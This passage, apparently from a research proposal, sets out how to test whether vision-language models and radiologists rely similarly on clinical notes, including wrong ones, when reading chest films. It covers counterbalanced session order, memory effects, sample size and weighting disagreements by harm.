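Each reader would give a probability and a decision, and could flag that the note and film don't seem to belong together or defer the case. The scoring must penalize deferring, since otherwise a reader could avoid every error by deferring every case. Models should give their probabilities in words, as the experts do, and receive images at the same resolution as the experts.

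Models should also answer several wordings of each question. Lotfinia and colleagues measured the share of Qwen3-VL's correct answers that changed after they covered the marked region. That share rose from 17.5% to 22.4% when they added "You are a radiologist" to the prompt. Restrepo and colleagues measured a model's agreement with itself across wordings, which is comparable to a radiologist's agreement with herself when she rereads a film.

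An independent reference standard should determine who was right. For pneumonia, this could be a CT scan from the same day. Later follow-up is harder to interpret. When radiologists in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no embolism in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnoses may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clots.

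Using a panel of experts as the reference is more convenient, but it makes accuracy almost the same thing as agreement with experts. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyses the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, also takes the five specialists' average as the reference.

### Order and memory

If every reader saw the film alone first and the wrong note last, fatigue and practice would look like effects of the note. Counterbalancing prevents this by varying the order. In the design below, each reader sees a quarter of the cases in each form in every session, and each form directly follows every other form equally often.

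| Cases | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Film | Note | Film, wrong note | Film, own note |
| Group B | Note | Film, own note | Film | Film, wrong note |
| Group C | Film, own note | Film, wrong note | Note | Film |
| Group D | Film, wrong note | Film | Film, own note | Note |

Lotfinia and colleagues rotated their altered films in a similar way, but only films with a finding came back in later sessions, which could have revealed the answer. Every film should return equally often, whatever the diagnosis.

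Memory can bias a comparison between two readings even when their order is counterbalanced. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, radiologists read the same 50 films twice, with the order balanced but no fixed gap between readings. A radiologist who remembers her first answer may repeat it in either order, which makes the change between conditions look too small. A model that starts each case afresh has no such memory, so radiologists could seem to rely less on notes than models do only because they remember their earlier answers.

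To limit the effect of readers remembering cases, a study can leave a long gap between sessions or never show a reader the same case twice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the largest part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 in each condition. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* points out that this design can't show how one radiologist's answer to the same case changes between conditions. A study could repeat cases for most readers and include a group with no repeats to check how much memory affects their answers.

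### Conflict rates and sample size

Mixed-up notes are rare in hospitals, but a test needs plenty of them. If one note in 200 were wrong, a reader would need 20,000 cases to see 100 wrong notes. The block with half the notes wrong can supply most of the conflicts, and the more reliable block can show whether readers behave differently when mistakes are unusual. Researchers can then calculate overall accuracy for a realistic rate of wrong notes. For example, a model that gets 90% of cases right when the note is correct and 20% when it is wrong would have an overall accuracy of 89.65% if one note in 200 were wrong.

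Small samples can't support a claim that a model matches experts. In the example with 100 cases, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.38 runs from about 0.17 to 0.60. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider when readers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the cases, with replacement, and recalculating kappa each time. Flip rates are uncertain too. If a radiologist follows the wrong note in 30 of 100 conflicts, her true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 40%.

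Failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence that a model matches an expert. Lotfinia and colleagues instead tested whether the difference was reliably smaller than 10 percentage points, a margin they chose before the radiologists read the balanced set. No system was equivalent to either radiologist. But on questions that require the film, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 counted as equivalent in balanced accuracy to the text-only MedGemma, even though they were significantly more accurate. The margin is therefore too wide to establish that a model matches a radiologist, since models that see the film can count as equivalent to one that doesn't.

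### Weighting disagreements by harm

Two models can agree with an expert equally often but do very different amounts of harm. The hypothetical models below each disagree with the same radiologist on 50 of 1,000 cases. A false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does nine, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

| Disagreement | Change in harm per case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a finding the expert caught | +9 | 10 | 30 |
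| Model raises a false alarm the expert avoided | +1 | 30 | 10 |
| Model catches a finding the expert missed | −9 | 5 | 5 |
| Model avoids a false alarm the expert raised | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total disagreements** | | **50** | **50** |
| **Harm compared with the expert** | | **+70** | **+230** |

Both models agree with the expert on 95% of cases. They also have the same accuracy and the same error consistency with her, so none of these measures would show that Model B adds more than three times as much harm as the other model.

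The result depends on the weights. With the two-to-one ratio of the median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the models add 35 and 55 units, a much smaller gap. A study should therefore report harm for a range of ratios.

Which radiologist is better to imitate also depends on how common the disease is. On the balanced cases, Nguyen missed 14% of findings and raised false alarms on 14% of films without one, while Adams missed 10% and raised false alarms on 26%. Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as nine. If half of 1,000 patients have the finding, these rates give 700 units of harm for Nguyen and 580 for Adams. If only a tenth have it, the totals are 252 for Nguyen and 324 for Adams.

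### What existing studies already provide

Several studies meet parts of this protocol:

| Study | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists' probabilities with and without the history, with repeated cases for some readers | Wrong notes, notes alone and a VLM |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | Radiologists and VLMs reading the same altered films in rotated order | Clinical notes and a reference standard independent of reports |
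| Restrepo and colleagues | Films alone, text alone, matching and swapped pairs, and several wordings | Experts and stated reliability |
| Barua and colleagues | Text and images at several levels of reliability, with weights for each model | Experts and medical cases |

The dermatopathology trial by Elmore and colleagues included a control condition worth copying, in which participants reread slides without a second opinion. The trial did not include models.

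The easiest next step may need no new expert readings. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how the clinical history changed radiologists' probabilities for 324 patients, and other researchers have already reused those probabilities. Anyone with access to the films and histories could run a VLM on the same patients and compare how much the history changes its probabilities with how much it changed the radiologists'. This would cover only accurate histories, but it would measure reliance agreement directly.

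### Objections

This design would take a lot of expert time. If ten radiologists each read 200 cases in all four forms, then 200 new cases in the reliable block, they would complete 10,000 readings. At 148 seconds per reading, the average time that junior radiologists took to write a full report in the trial by Bai and colleagues, each reader would need about 41 hours. However, Agarwal and colleagues collected more than 20,000 readings. The reliable block would also contain only about 100 wrong notes across all ten readers, about half of them from patients with the opposite diagnosis, so it would give only a rough estimate of how experts treat rare mistakes.

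Models may change before such a study is finished, but researchers could reuse the expert readings to test each new model on the same cases. They would have to keep the cases private so that developers couldn't train on them.

A more serious objection is that the cases are artificial. A random patient's note may be easier to reject than a real mistake, such as an outdated diagnosis copied forward for years. Some of the wrong notes should therefore be real errors from hospital records, analysed separately from the random swaps. Radiologists also rarely diagnose from a note alone, so the probabilities they give in that condition may be poor. This would affect the fitted weights, which depend on those probabilities, but not the comparison between a film with its own note and the same film with a wrong one.

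Experts who know they are in a test may also check notes more carefully than they would on a busy night shift. Hiding wrong notes among real cases would solve this but could harm patients. A safer option is to add test cases from past patients to a radiologist's normal worklist, provided she agrees in advance and a system stops test reports from reaching a ward. This would be harder to arrange than a laboratory study, and it couldn't include the note-only condition without revealing the test.
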